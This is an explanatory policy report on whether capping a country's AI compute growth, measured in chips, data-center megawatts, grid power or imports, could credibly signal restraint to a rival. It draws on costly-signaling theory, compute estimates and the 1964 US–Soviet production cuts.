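# Capping the growth of a country's AI computing capacity as a sign of restraint

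## What a cap on compute growth is and why a state might offer one

A cap on compute growth is a commitment not to increase a country's AI compute by more than a stated amount or percentage in a stated period. AI compute means the specialised chips that train and operate AI systems, the data centers that house those chips and the electricity that powers them. A state could keep such a commitment by approving fewer data centers, importing fewer chips or allotting less electricity to AI. Governments have many domestic reasons to take these steps, but a cap becomes a signal of restraint when a state offers it to show a rival that it is not seeking dominance.

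A country's stock of AI compute, which is all it has at a given date, is easy to confuse with its yearly addition, which is what it installs in twelve months. Analysts usually express both in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same processing speed. In *AI Chip Sales*, the research organisation Epoch AI calculates a chip's H100-equivalent by dividing the number of 8-bit operations it can perform per second by the number an H100 can perform.

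A growth cap in the strict sense limits how much a country's total stock of computing capacity can grow each year. Suppose a country starts the year with 10 million H100-equivalents and installs 15 million more. It ends the year with 25 million, and at the same rate of growth it would have 62.5 million a year later. Under a growth cap of 20 percent, it could add 2 million in the first year and 2.4 million in the second, for a total of 14.4 million. If it instead promised to hold yearly additions at 15 million, its stock could reach 40 million over the same two years.

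### Declarations, training limits and halts

A declaration tells other states how much compute a country has but doesn't limit how much it can add. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for international AI agreements and expect most existing capacity to come under monitoring through declarations that states make on joining. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a UN Scientific Advisory Board brief by independent scientists, describes a related scheme in which developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the companies that supply the compute would check the notice before granting access. That scheme doesn't require anyone to build less. A growth cap still needs a declaration, because other states can't calculate how much new capacity a 20 percent cap allows unless they know how much the country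 already has.

A limit on the size of a training run restricts the number of operations that go into one model but not the number of chips in the country, so a state could comply with it while doubling its stock of chips every year. Conversely, a country whose stock was frozen at 10 million H100-equivalents could keep training very large models if it was willing to take chips away from other work. Epoch AI has put the largest publicly known training run, for xAI's model Grok 4, at about 5×10²⁶ operations, though newer models may well have passed that. A million H100s working at 40 percent of their 16-bit speed would perform that many operations in roughly two weeks.

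A full halt sets growth at zero, and the stricter versions also switch off existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a regime in which inspectors can shut down a whole facility as a last resort and any chip factory that nobody can track must stop production. Two of their eight proposals include caps on chip production, which most resemble a national growth cap. A production cap reduces the number of chips in the world, whereas a national cap reduces only the number that one country accumulates, and the chips it forgoes may go to another buyer. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project on Europe's position in AI, assumes that manufacturers already produce at close to maximum capacity. If that is right, one country's cap would mostly redistribute compute, and whether this reassures the rival depends a good deal on who gets the chips.

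### Why compute is the thing to limit

AI systems also depend on data, algorithms and skilled people, and a state could in principle promise to restrain any of these. The UN Scientific Advisory Board gives five reasons for preferring compute. Frontier AI requires it, and the computing resources used in training have roughly doubled every six months for a decade. It is detectable because large projects occupy large buildings. It is excludable, meaning one party can keep it from another, whereas anyone with access to an algorithm can copy it. It comes in countable units. Finally, few companies make compute or own much of it, and one manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, produces about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips.

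The supply chain behind TSMC is just as narrow. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips require, and that only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. An outsider estimating how many chips a country could have acquired therefore has only a few companies to watch.

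The amount of computing capacity that leading projects use supports the first of the Board's reasons. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 103,000 H100s in 2023, 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. If a country's total capacity stops growing, a program that needs this much hardware cannot grow for long without taking capacity from other users.

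Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million in operation worldwide. The rest served Google, Meta and many ordinary customers. A cap on the national stock would therefore restrain recommendation engines as well as weapons programs, and it would still let a government move existing chips from one to the other.

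Compute is also an imperfect guide to capability. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the United States has about 16 times China's computing capacity for training AI, but that the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind, according to *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, an article on the Russian trade site ServerNews. The institute attributes this partly to distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that dangerous systems may require less compute over time, which would let more actors build them. Still, no other input is a better candidate for a cap, since outsiders have no comparable way of counting ideas.

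### How much there is, and how fast it grows

Public estimates of the world's stock of AI chips rely heavily on Epoch AI, which reconstructs sales from company accounts, analysts' figures and press reports. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave a total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI now estimates that about 20 million had been sold by the end of 2025 and that 16 million of those were running, assuming that a chip takes about three months to go from sale to operation.

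Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 20.2 million frontier AI chips is almost certainly a count of H100-equivalents, not physical chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Google holds around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents. The number of physical chips differs because one recent Google chip, the TPUv7, counts for about 2.3 H100s and many older chips count for less than one.

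The total is uncertain even in the right unit. Most of the ranges in Epoch AI's sales data span a factor of about two. The count also includes delivered chips that haven't been installed, and it makes no explicit deduction for retired ones. The total is also quickly going out of date. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that total 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. Extrapolating that pace through 2026 would put the stock at around 50 million at the end of the year.

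Estimates of the American share of AI compute agree fairly well. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, puts the American share of high-performance AI compute at around 75 percent in 2025. The American share of new computing power is rising. According to the investment newsletter Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, which relays Epoch's data, the United States received 60 to 63 percent of it in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026.

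China is another matter, and the published totals differ by a factor of four.

| Estimate | China's compute (million H100-equivalents) | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Koopmanschap and Barten, from Epoch's data | 1.1 | Chips attributed to China in Epoch's ownership data |
| Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* | about 2 (implied) | Adds smuggled chips, through 2025 |
| ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* | 2.8 | Legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic chips and capacity rented abroad, April 2026 |
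| Institute for Progress, through ServerNews | 4.6 | The same four sources, later in 2026 |

The estimates differ partly because some are for later dates and partly because analysts chose to include different things. The second row is derived from the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China, roughly a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Smuggled chips would also account for much of the gap between the 10 percent share above and the 5 percent that Europe 2031 gives. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, reached its estimate of 2.8 million by two independent methods but claims accuracy only to within an order of magnitude. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat their figures for China as lower bounds. Outsiders would therefore not know the baseline for a Chinese promise to grow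 by no more than a given percentage, though they would roughly know the baseline for an American one.

Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence is not statistically significant. The total stock of computing capacity tripled during 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, and has grown an average of 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Europe 2031 gives a lower estimate of about 2.2-fold a year at present, falling to 1.25-fold by 2031 as the supply of lithography machines tightens. If that forecast is right, a cap of 25 percent a year would be severe today but would not constrain growth in 2031.

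Electrical power is another measure of the same build-up. Europe 2031 puts the world's AI data centers at about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 and expects around 370 by 2031, an average growth of about 65 percent a year. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives only "over 10 gigawatts" for the 15 million H100-equivalents in January, but Epoch's power data cover the chips alone, and a whole data center draws about twice as much. Correcting for this and using 20 million H100-equivalents instead of 15 million raises the lower figure to about 27 gigawatts, close to Europe 2031's 30. Individual companies have grown faster than the total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI tripled its data-center power in 2024 and again in 2025.

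### The fear behind the promise, and the owners of the chips

A rival may see these curves as preparation for a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others. Whether AI could deliver such a lead is an open question, but a government may still fear that an early lead would widen by itself. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe this feedback loop among companies. A company that gets its data centers running sooner can train stronger models, which are then better tools for producing the next generation. A defence ministry can infer from the same loop that a country that falls behind might never catch up.

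Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that authoritarian powers will gain the means of "military dominance abroad" if they pull ahead, and that democracies should therefore build partnerships to "collectively dominate the AI value chain". They say they want to shift relative progress rather than accelerate progress generally. That is unlikely to reassure Beijing, since relative position is what a rival worries about. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists arms-race dynamics and direct confrontation between major powers among the risks that experts associate with this competition.

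A government with no plan to dominate has trouble proving it, because a data center looks the same whatever its owner intends to do with it. By capping the growth of its computing capacity, it would give up some of the hardware it would need to dominate, and a rival might be able to check this by counting the government's chips.

A government that offers a cap usually does not own most of the chips it would limit. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Their capital expenditures reached $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI*. An American president who offered a cap would be promising to limit private companies' investment, and would need legislation,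 permits or import rules to do it. The companies would have good reason to resist. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt American data center about $550 million over its life. However, five large firms are easier to bind and monitor than thousands of small ones.

Private ownership also makes it unclear what counts as a country's compute. An American company can build data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a Chinese company can rent chips in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that China gets roughly a fifth of its compute by renting abroad. A country's total therefore depends on whether compute is counted by location, owner or user. If a state promises a cap without specifying which total it covers, its compute could grow in ways that are technically permitted but look like cheating to a rival.

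No state seems to have promised slower compute growth to reassure a rival, though a private offer could have escaped notice. The prominent examples of states restricting compute involve limits on other countries' access to it. In November 2026, ChinaTalk reports, the US Commerce Department began to require a license for supplying chips to foreign data centers that give Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. Judgements about growth caps therefore have to draw on related cases. Arms control offers experience with promised limits on things that states could count and had reason to hide. Pauses on data-center building, such as those in Singapore and Ireland, are evidence of whether a government can slow construction and what happens when it tries, although neither government was trying to reassure a military rival. Chip export controls show how well outsiders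 can track the hardware when someone wants to hide it. Current proposals for AI agreements have the most detailed rules, but no state has yet had to follow them.

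## What a rival can infer from slower growth

When a country's AI compute grows more slowly, a rival has to work out why. The country may be content with its position, short of electricity or waiting for better chips. Its government can say it wants no advantage, but a government that did want one would say the same. Scholars of international relations therefore look for costly signals, which are actions that persuade because a state with the feared intentions would lose too much by taking them.

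### Four kinds of cost

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to make their words believable. They can sink costs by doing something expensive at once, such as mobilising troops, or tie their hands, typically with a public commitment that voters will punish them for breaking. A sunk cost can't be recovered whatever happens next, so it can show only how much a state cares about the issue. Tying hands makes breaking the commitment less attractive, and leaders lose nothing by it as long as they keep the commitment.

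Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two more kinds of costly signal by sorting signals by when the state bears the loss and whether that loss depends on what the state does later. The last column below applies this classification to a growth cap.

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Does it depend on later conduct? | Example under a growth cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | Fees for cancelling chip orders |
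| Installment | Later | No | Salaries of inspectors hired on long contracts |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, the state pays only if it breaks its word | Lost reputation after abandoning a public cap |
| Reducible | Now | Yes, the state recovers some of it by keeping its word | A deposit that a third party returns for compliance |

The main cost of a cap is the compute a country forgoes each year, which comes closest to an installment cost. Quek warns that a state can sometimes stop paying installments, and that the signal may then need tied hands to support it. A government that caps growth one year and lifts the cap the next has given up only one year's growth, however long it promised to keep the cap. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which applied the four kinds of cost to AI, also counts accounting tools for data-center chips as an installment cost.

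Quek tested all four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults. They read that Country X had threatened war over a piece of territory, at a cost to itself of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat. When the costs were sunk, installment or tied-hands, only a cost of 10 made the threat more credible than a cost of 0. Reducible costs raised credibility even at 2. The participants judged threats, not reassurances, and probably few were officials. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that a cap set slightly below a country's expected growth would convince a rival of its restraint.

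### Bearable for one state, too expensive for another

Even a large sacrifice doesn't demonstrate restraint if every kind of state would make it, or if none would. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, showed that trustworthy states can reassure each other when they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. For a growth cap, this requires that a state content with its position can bear the slower growth, while a state seeking dominance would find the sacrifice too great.

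Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, explain the mechanism through a game that Kydd devised. Two states each choose whether to cooperate or compete, see what the other did, and then choose again with more at stake. Either state loses if it cooperates while the other competes, but only a hostile state would rather exploit a cooperative partner than cooperate with it. The first-round stakes must therefore be high enough that a hostile state won't pass up the chance to exploit its partner, but low enough that a benign state can bear the loss if it has misjudged the other side.

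The payoffs in their example show how wide that range is. Two benign states that both cooperate receive 2 each, and a state that cooperates alone receives −1. A state that competes against a cooperator receives 1 if it is benign and 2 if it is hostile. If both compete, both receive 0. Let t be the probability that the other state is benign, and let the first round count for a fraction α of the second. If t is below one half, first-round cooperation reliably identifies a benign state when

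2t ≤ α ≤ 2t / (1 − 2t).

The lower limit on α comes from the hostile state's choice. That state expects 2tα if it competes at once, or α(2t − 1) now and 2t later if it feigns cooperation. It does at least as well by competing at once when α is at least 2t. The upper limit comes from the benign state, which expects α(3t − 1) + 2t if it cooperates and αt if it competes.

If there is a 25 percent chance that the other side is benign, the first step must matter at least half as much as the second, and at most equally. At 10 percent, it must matter 20 to 25 percent as much. Kydd is right that a suitable step exists however little the two states trust each other, but there is little room for error in choosing it when the rival is very suspicious. If a country's AI compute would otherwise grow 2.5-fold in a year, or by 150 percent, a rival could infer nothing from a 200 percent cap on growth because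 the cap wouldn't constrain the country. But even a benign state might be afraid to halt growth completely while its rival keeps building.

Yoder and Haynes then had people play the game in a laboratory. Benign players recognised each other best when the first-round stakes were intermediate, as Kydd's theory implies. But they cooperated much less often than it predicts, and low initial trust reduced cooperation even when the stakes were intermediate. Governments know more about each other than laboratory subjects do, so the shortfall may be smaller in practice, though I wouldn't count on it disappearing.

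### Why a state seeking dominance might pay too

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could reassure rivals who fear that AI will give it a decisive strategic advantage. They conclude that sunk costs would fail to reassure them. In their model, a state may incur a sunk cost m to signal restraint, and its rival then decides whether to start a preventive war that would reduce the state's payoff by c. If there is no war, the state obtains the advantage. An aggressive state gains V by exploiting it, and a restrained state gains nothing.

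If the rival attacks any state that doesn't signal restraint, a restrained state will sacrifice up to c, its loss from a war, to avoid one. An aggressive state will sacrifice up to c + V, because peace also gives it the chance to dominate, which is worth V to it. If c is 10 and V is 50, the restrained state would give up at most 10 and the aggressive one as much as 60, so any sacrifice large enough to deter the aggressive state from signaling would also deter the restrained one.

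In this model, though, the state obtains the advantage however much it pays. Patell and Guest define restraint as not using such an advantage and leave out measures that stop a state from acquiring one. A growth cap is such a measure, so their result doesn't carry over directly. Suppose capping spares a state an expected loss of w from its rival's reaction but lowers its chance of dominance from p to q. A contented state will accept any cap that costs less than w. An aggressive state will accept only a cap that costs less than w − (p − q)V, because it also gives up part of its chance to dominate.

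Suppose w is 10, dominance is again worth 50, and the cap cuts the chance of dominance from 30 to 15 percent. On top of that reduced chance, the contented state would accept a loss of up to 10 from the cap, and the aggressive state only 2.5. Only the contented state would therefore accept a cap that imposed a loss of 5, so the rival could tell the two apart. If the government could keep its chance at 30 percent by moving existing chips into a military program, both would accept a loss of up to 10 and the rival would learn nothing.

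Accepting a cap would also show nothing about a state's intentions if any state that refused were threatened with certain war. An aggressive state would have no chance of dominance if it refused, so it would accept the cap as other states would. The cap might still protect the rival by slowing the hardware build-up.

Patell and Guest raise two further problems that do apply to caps. First, a cost that looks heavy today may look trivial to a state that AI has made far richer. Second, intentions change, because governments change and power may alter the people who hold it. If a rival sees a 20 percent chance that the present government seeks dominance, and a 25 percent chance that a contented government will give way to an ambitious one, it faces a 40 percent chance of dealing with an ambitious government later.

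### How far the odds should move

Suppose a rival thinks a state is equally likely to be seeking dominance or to be commercially minded, wanting AI mainly for its economic benefits. The rival also believes that a commercial state would adopt a certain cap with probability 0.4, and a dominance-seeker with probability 0.1. Out of 100 states of each kind, 40 commercial states and 10 dominance-seekers would adopt the cap. If the rival sees the state adopt it, the rival should lower its estimate that the state seeks dominance from 50 percent to 10 in 50, or 20 percent.

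These probabilities are invented, but they make it possible to compare the cap with other things a rival might see.

| What the rival sees | Probability if commercial | Probability if seeking dominance | New estimate of dominance-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cap that is clearly voluntary | 0.40 | 0.10 | 20% |
| Slow growth, with an even chance that a power shortage would have caused it anyway | 0.70 | 0.55 | 44% |
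| Slow growth that a power shortage forced on both kinds of state equally | Same | Same | 50% |
| No cap | 0.60 | 0.90 | 60% |

How much a cap changes a rival's estimate depends on the ratio between the two probabilities. If 90 percent of commercial states and 80 percent of dominance-seekers would adopt a cap, seeing it would lower the estimated chance that a state seeks dominance only from 50 to 47 percent. The result also depends on the rival's initial estimate. A rival that was 80 percent sure of hostile intentions would lower its estimate to 50 percent after seeing the voluntary cap, which may not be enough to change its policy.

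In the second row, the state may have made a real sacrifice, but its rival can't tell the sacrifice from a shortage and so discounts most of it. A state that wants credit for slowing down would do best to do so while it visibly has the electricity, money and chips to keep growing.

Real governments don't weigh evidence this neatly. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) argues that leaders rely on their own theories and vivid personal impressions, sometimes ignoring costly signals, while intelligence agencies concentrate on an adversary's military inventory. An agency might therefore notice that a rival is adding fewer chips, but its leader might dismiss this. Public skepticism could add to the problem, since *Quick on the Draw* finds evidence that Americans believe hostile acts more readily than conciliatory ones.

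### Slower growth for other reasons

A state can turn down compute without signalling restraint, as China did with Nvidia's H200 chip. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Washington had approved purchases by around 10 Chinese companies of up to 75,000 chips each, or about 750,000 in total. An H200 has the same processing speed as an H100, so that many chips would have added between a sixth and two-thirds to China's stock, depending on which published estimate is right. By late May 2026 Nvidia had delivered none. President Trump said that China "chose not to" approve the purchases because it wanted to develop its own chips.

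Fudan University gives other reasons. Washington wanted a share of the revenue and required the chips to pass through the United States for testing, which raised fears in China of tampering and hidden access. Beijing also didn't want critical infrastructure to depend on a supply that Washington could cut off. Chinese-made accelerators already made up more than 41 percent of shipments in China in 2025, and Chinese foundries were expanding. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Beijing was requiring state-funded data centers to use only domestic AI chips, which fits the aim of avoiding dependence on American supply.

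China's refusal of foreign chips is poor evidence of restraint, even though it may have left Chinese companies with much less compute. A China seeking dominance would have at least as much reason to want a secure supply as a commercially minded one. An American analyst could reasonably read the refusal as preparation for faster growth later, with hardware that Washington can't withhold. To show restraint, Beijing would have to turn down the foreign chips and also hold back its own production.

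Washington's later restrictions on chips and rented computing reveal even less about Chinese intentions, because China didn't choose them. The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* quotes a Shanghai investor who calls the short-term effect a "total lockdown" and says the restrictions have made everyone more determined to switch to domestic chips. If China's computing growth slows in the following year, an analyst would struggle to separate any voluntary restraint from the effect of these rules.

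In the United States, local opposition is one of the main alternatives to restraint as an explanation for slower growth. According to an opinion article in The Brussels Times, local opposition blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The article gives no source for the count and doesn't separate cancelled projects from late ones, so the lost capacity may be worth much less than $130 billion. Meanwhile, the five largest builders were more than doubling their capital spending, so even a large number of blocked projects needn't mean that national growth is slowing.

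If growth in US computing capacity did slow because residents objected to higher electricity bills, Beijing would learn little about Washington's intentions from the objections themselves, but it might learn something from the federal response. A government seeking dominance would be more likely to override the objections, perhaps by declaring an emergency, while one that let them stand would be giving up compute it could have had. Letting them stand would still be weak evidence of restraint, since the government might lack the legal power or the votes to intervene. Beijing would also have to rule out borrowing costs as the reason for the slowdown. The Brussels Times reports that investors charge AI-linked borrowers about 115 basis points over safe debt, against 78 for comparable borrowers generally.

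A proposal to slow down can also lose its value as a sign of restraint because of the measures proposed with it. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI developers to pace their progress but paired this with tighter export controls meant to preserve the democracies' lead. According to The Brussels Times, China's foreign ministry dismissed the call as fearmongering, and the state-run *Global Times* described it as a Cold War playbook. Amodei doesn't speak for the American government, but Beijing had some reason to be unmoved, since a country seeking dominance would also accept a slowdown that froze its own lead.

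### The cuts in bomb material of 1964

On 20 April 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to reassure each other, without a treaty, by announcing parallel cuts in their planned production of materials for nuclear weapons. President Lyndon Johnson ordered a further reduction in enriched uranium over four years. Together with earlier cuts, this would lower American production of enriched uranium by 40 percent and of plutonium by 20 percent. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, promised to stop building two large plutonium reactors, substantially reduce production of uranium-235 for weapons over several years, and assign more material to peaceful uses.

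Much of the American production was surplus. The United States had built its plants for the rapid expansion of the 1950s and was approaching the largest arsenal it would ever have. Johnson defended the cuts as matching production to need. A president with no interest in reassuring Moscow might well have made the same cuts to save money, so they were a weaker sign of restraint. Nobody outside the Soviet Union could judge how much Khrushchev was giving up, because he published no figures for current or planned uranium production.

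Neither leader offered inspections. American satellites could photograph known Soviet sites and might show whether work on a large reactor had stopped. They couldn't show that Moscow had dropped a reactor from a plan Washington had never seen, and they revealed little about how much uranium an enrichment plant was producing. The Soviets could monitor American cuts more easily, because the American government announced its reactor closures.

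The United States stopped making highly enriched uranium for weapons in 1964 and closed most of its plutonium reactors by 1971. Khrushchev lost power in October 1964, six months after his promise to cut production. The Soviet Union kept making highly enriched uranium for weapons until the late 1980s, and by later estimates its arsenal grew from about 5,000 warheads in 1964 to about 40,000 in 1986. The announcements may have helped the thaw that followed the Cuban missile crisis, but the 1963 test ban and hotline were already contributing to it. The cuts didn't lead to a binding limit on bomb material.

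### Questions for a rival's analyst

Johnson's surplus shows why an analyst should first estimate how much capacity would have grown without the cap. The best comparison is a forecast made before the state announced the cap, because afterwards the government has a reason to exaggerate what it had planned to build. If that forecast was for 30 percent growth and the cap is 25 percent, the state has given up very little. An analyst should also check whether shortages of power, chips or credit would have held growth below the cap anyway.

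What a rival can infer from slower growth also depends on who bears the loss. When residents block a data center, the developer loses money and the government may lose nothing. A government that forces a cap on its most powerful companies takes on a political fight and loses some tax revenue and growth. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* cautions that companies may see the costs of a signal differently from governments, and a foreign analyst can easily confuse the two perspectives. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private AI laboratory, as an extension of American state power. Analysts who think this way might credit Washington with restraint when a company had only made a commercial decision, or blame it for expansion it didn't order.

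The faster the state could reverse the slowdown, the less it has given up. A buyer that postpones a chip order can renew it next quarter if the manufacturer has stock. A country that has built neither the data center nor its power supply needs much longer to catch up, so its rival has more time to notice and respond. An analyst should estimate this delay in months and compare it with the time the rival would need to react. Because leaders can be replaced, as Khrushchev was, the analyst should also consider how quickly the next government could reverse the slowdown.

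Finally, the analyst has to find out whether the cap slows the use of computing that the rival fears most. Even under a complete freeze, a military program with 1 million of a country's 10 million H100-equivalents could grow fivefold if the government took 4 million from civilian work. A commercially minded state would find that loss painful, but a state seeking dominance might consider it worthwhile. An analyst who can't see how the government divides its chips should therefore treat the two kinds of state as almost equally likely to accept the cap, and change the estimate of the government's intentions only slightly.

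## Choosing what to cap: chips, data-center capacity or electricity

A government that wants to show restraint by capping its AI computing capacity has to specify what it will cap. It could limit the total performance of the AI chips installed in the country, its imports of those chips, the power capacity of its data centers, or the grid electricity it allots to AI. These quantities usually rise together, but a government can hold one nearly constant while another keeps growing.

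| What the state caps | Unit | Who could enforce it in the United States | Who could enforce it in China | Main ways around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed chips | Total performance | Nobody, without a new law | State planners and the industry ministry | Unreported chips, data centers abroad |
| Chip imports | Performance entering per year | The president and customs, under trade law | Customs and the commerce ministry | Domestic production, smuggling |
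| Data-center capacity | Megawatts a site can use | States and counties, through permits | National and provincial planners | More efficient chips, conversion of ordinary data centers |
| Grid power for AI | Megawatts delivered | State utility regulators and grid operators | Planners and the state-owned grid companies | On-site generators, AI work labelled as something else |

Installed computing performance is the closest measure of what a rival fears. Capping chips, data-center capacity or electricity instead may be easier for a government to enforce or for outsiders to observe.

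### Chips, TPP and megawatts

US export rules measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. If a chip can work at several precisions, the highest result counts. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a guide to the latest rules by the law firm WilmerHale, defines aggregate TPP as the sum of the TPPs of all the chips in a group. A million H100s have an aggregate TPP of about 15.8 billion.

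TPP and H100-equivalents can rate the same chip differently. Nvidia's B300 is unusually fast at 4-bit operations, which gives it a TPP of about 60,000, or 3.8 times that of an H100. By the 8-bit speed that Epoch AI uses for H100-equivalents, it counts as only about 2.5 H100s. The difference matters because the B300 already brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue, as The Decoder reported in January 2026. A state that counted in 8-bit terms and bought only B300s could add about 50 percent more TPP than its rival expected, so a cap has to specify the bit precision used for counting as well as the limit.

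Neither unit covers memory or the connections between chips, which largely determine how fast a large model can answer. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold. A cap on TPP would therefore miss much of the growth in agent capacity. Such a cap would still restrict growth far better than a cap on the number of chips, which a state could satisfy by buying fewer, faster ones.

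An analyst can estimate how much power a given number of chips needs by starting with the chip's rated power, which is 700 watts for an H100. Epoch AI multiplies this rating by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and losses in power distribution. That gives 1.75 kilowatts per H100, so a 100-megawatt facility could hold about 57,000 of them. The multiplier comes from one type of Nvidia server. With the rougher factor of two from Epoch AI's sales data, the same facility could hold about 71,000. Whoever sets a cap in megawatts also has to specify whether it covers the whole site or only the computing equipment, since less than half of the electricity goes to the chips.

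### How much a power cap lets through

Suppose the owner of that 100-megawatt facility replaces the H100s with Nvidia's B200s. Each B200 draws 1,000 watts and is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100. With the 2.5 multiplier, the building would hold 40,000 B200s, with the computing power of about 92,000 H100s. The owner would gain 60 percent more compute without using more electricity.

Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that AI hardware becomes roughly 40 percent more energy-efficient each year. If a state let the power for AI grow by 10 percent a year, its compute could grow by 54 percent a year, because 1.10 × 1.40 = 1.54. After three years, it would use a third more power and have about 3.7 times as much compute. To hold compute growth to 20 percent a year with a power limit alone, the state would have to cut AI's electricity by about 14 percent a year.

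The 54 percent figure holds only if the average chip in service improves as fast as the newest ones. If the state kept all its old chips and used new ones only for the extra 10 percent of power, compute would grow by just 14 percent in the first year. Normal replacement closes most of this gap. If a country retires its chips after five years, each new chip is more than five times as efficient as the one whose power it takes over. Once replacement has settled into a steady cycle, total compute rises by 40 percent a year even on constant power. A power cap might therefore look effective at first but limit compute less as old hardware is replaced.

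The 40 percent rate may be out of date. It comes from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), which found that the efficiency of leading chips had doubled every two years in 16-bit work. Axios reports that Nvidia's Blackwell generation delivers up to 50 times the performance per watt of the H100's generation. That is a best case, probably for running large models, since the B200's raw speed per watt is only about 1.6 times the H100's. But running models is a large part of what AI chips do, so 54 percent is better read as a cautious estimate than as an upper limit.

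The same power cap may also affect countries differently. If one country's chips become 40 percent more efficient each year and another's only 20 percent, a 10 percent annual limit on power growth would let the first country's compute grow by 54 percent a year and the second's by 32 percent. The second country would have good reason to refuse such a deal.

Better cooling is another way to add compute under a power cap. If the chips in a data center use 40 percent of its electricity and better cooling raises their share to 50 percent, the site can run a quarter more chips on the same supply. A cap on the power of the computing equipment would prevent this, but an inspector would need to look inside the building instead of reading the meter at the gate.

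A cap on grid power is also weak because a data center doesn't need the grid. American developers have had trouble getting connections, and *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) describes how they turned to their own gas-fired generators. xAI brought a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days this way. A site of that size could run about 80,000 H100s, none of which would count toward a cap on grid power. A government could extend the cap to private generators, but it would need a register of them.

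A grid operator cannot tell AI from other computing by how much electricity a building uses. A cloud company may run a chatbot, a payroll service and a film library on one site, and move work between sites in minutes. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that the electricity use of AI-focused data centers rose by 50 percent in 2025. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in the same year, according to Epoch AI. More efficient chips explain part of the gap, and new chips that were not yet running may explain more, but part of it probably comes from deciding which data centers count as AI-focused. Two governments negotiating a cap would have to agree on that definition, and each would prefer one that excluded its own data centers.

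### Why an import cap depends on who makes the chips

Suppose two countries each add 2 million H100-equivalents a year. The first imports all of them, while the second imports 800,000 and makes 1.2 million. If both promise to halve their imports, the first country's yearly addition falls by 50 percent and the second's by only 20 percent. The second country can also make up its loss by raising its own output by a third. An import cap is therefore a serious promise from a country without chip factories, but much weaker if the country can make its own chips.

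The United States leads in chip design but imports most of its AI chips from TSMC's factories in Taiwan, so an import cap would substantially limit the growth of its computing capacity for now. The effect would shrink as factories in Arizona made more of the chips.

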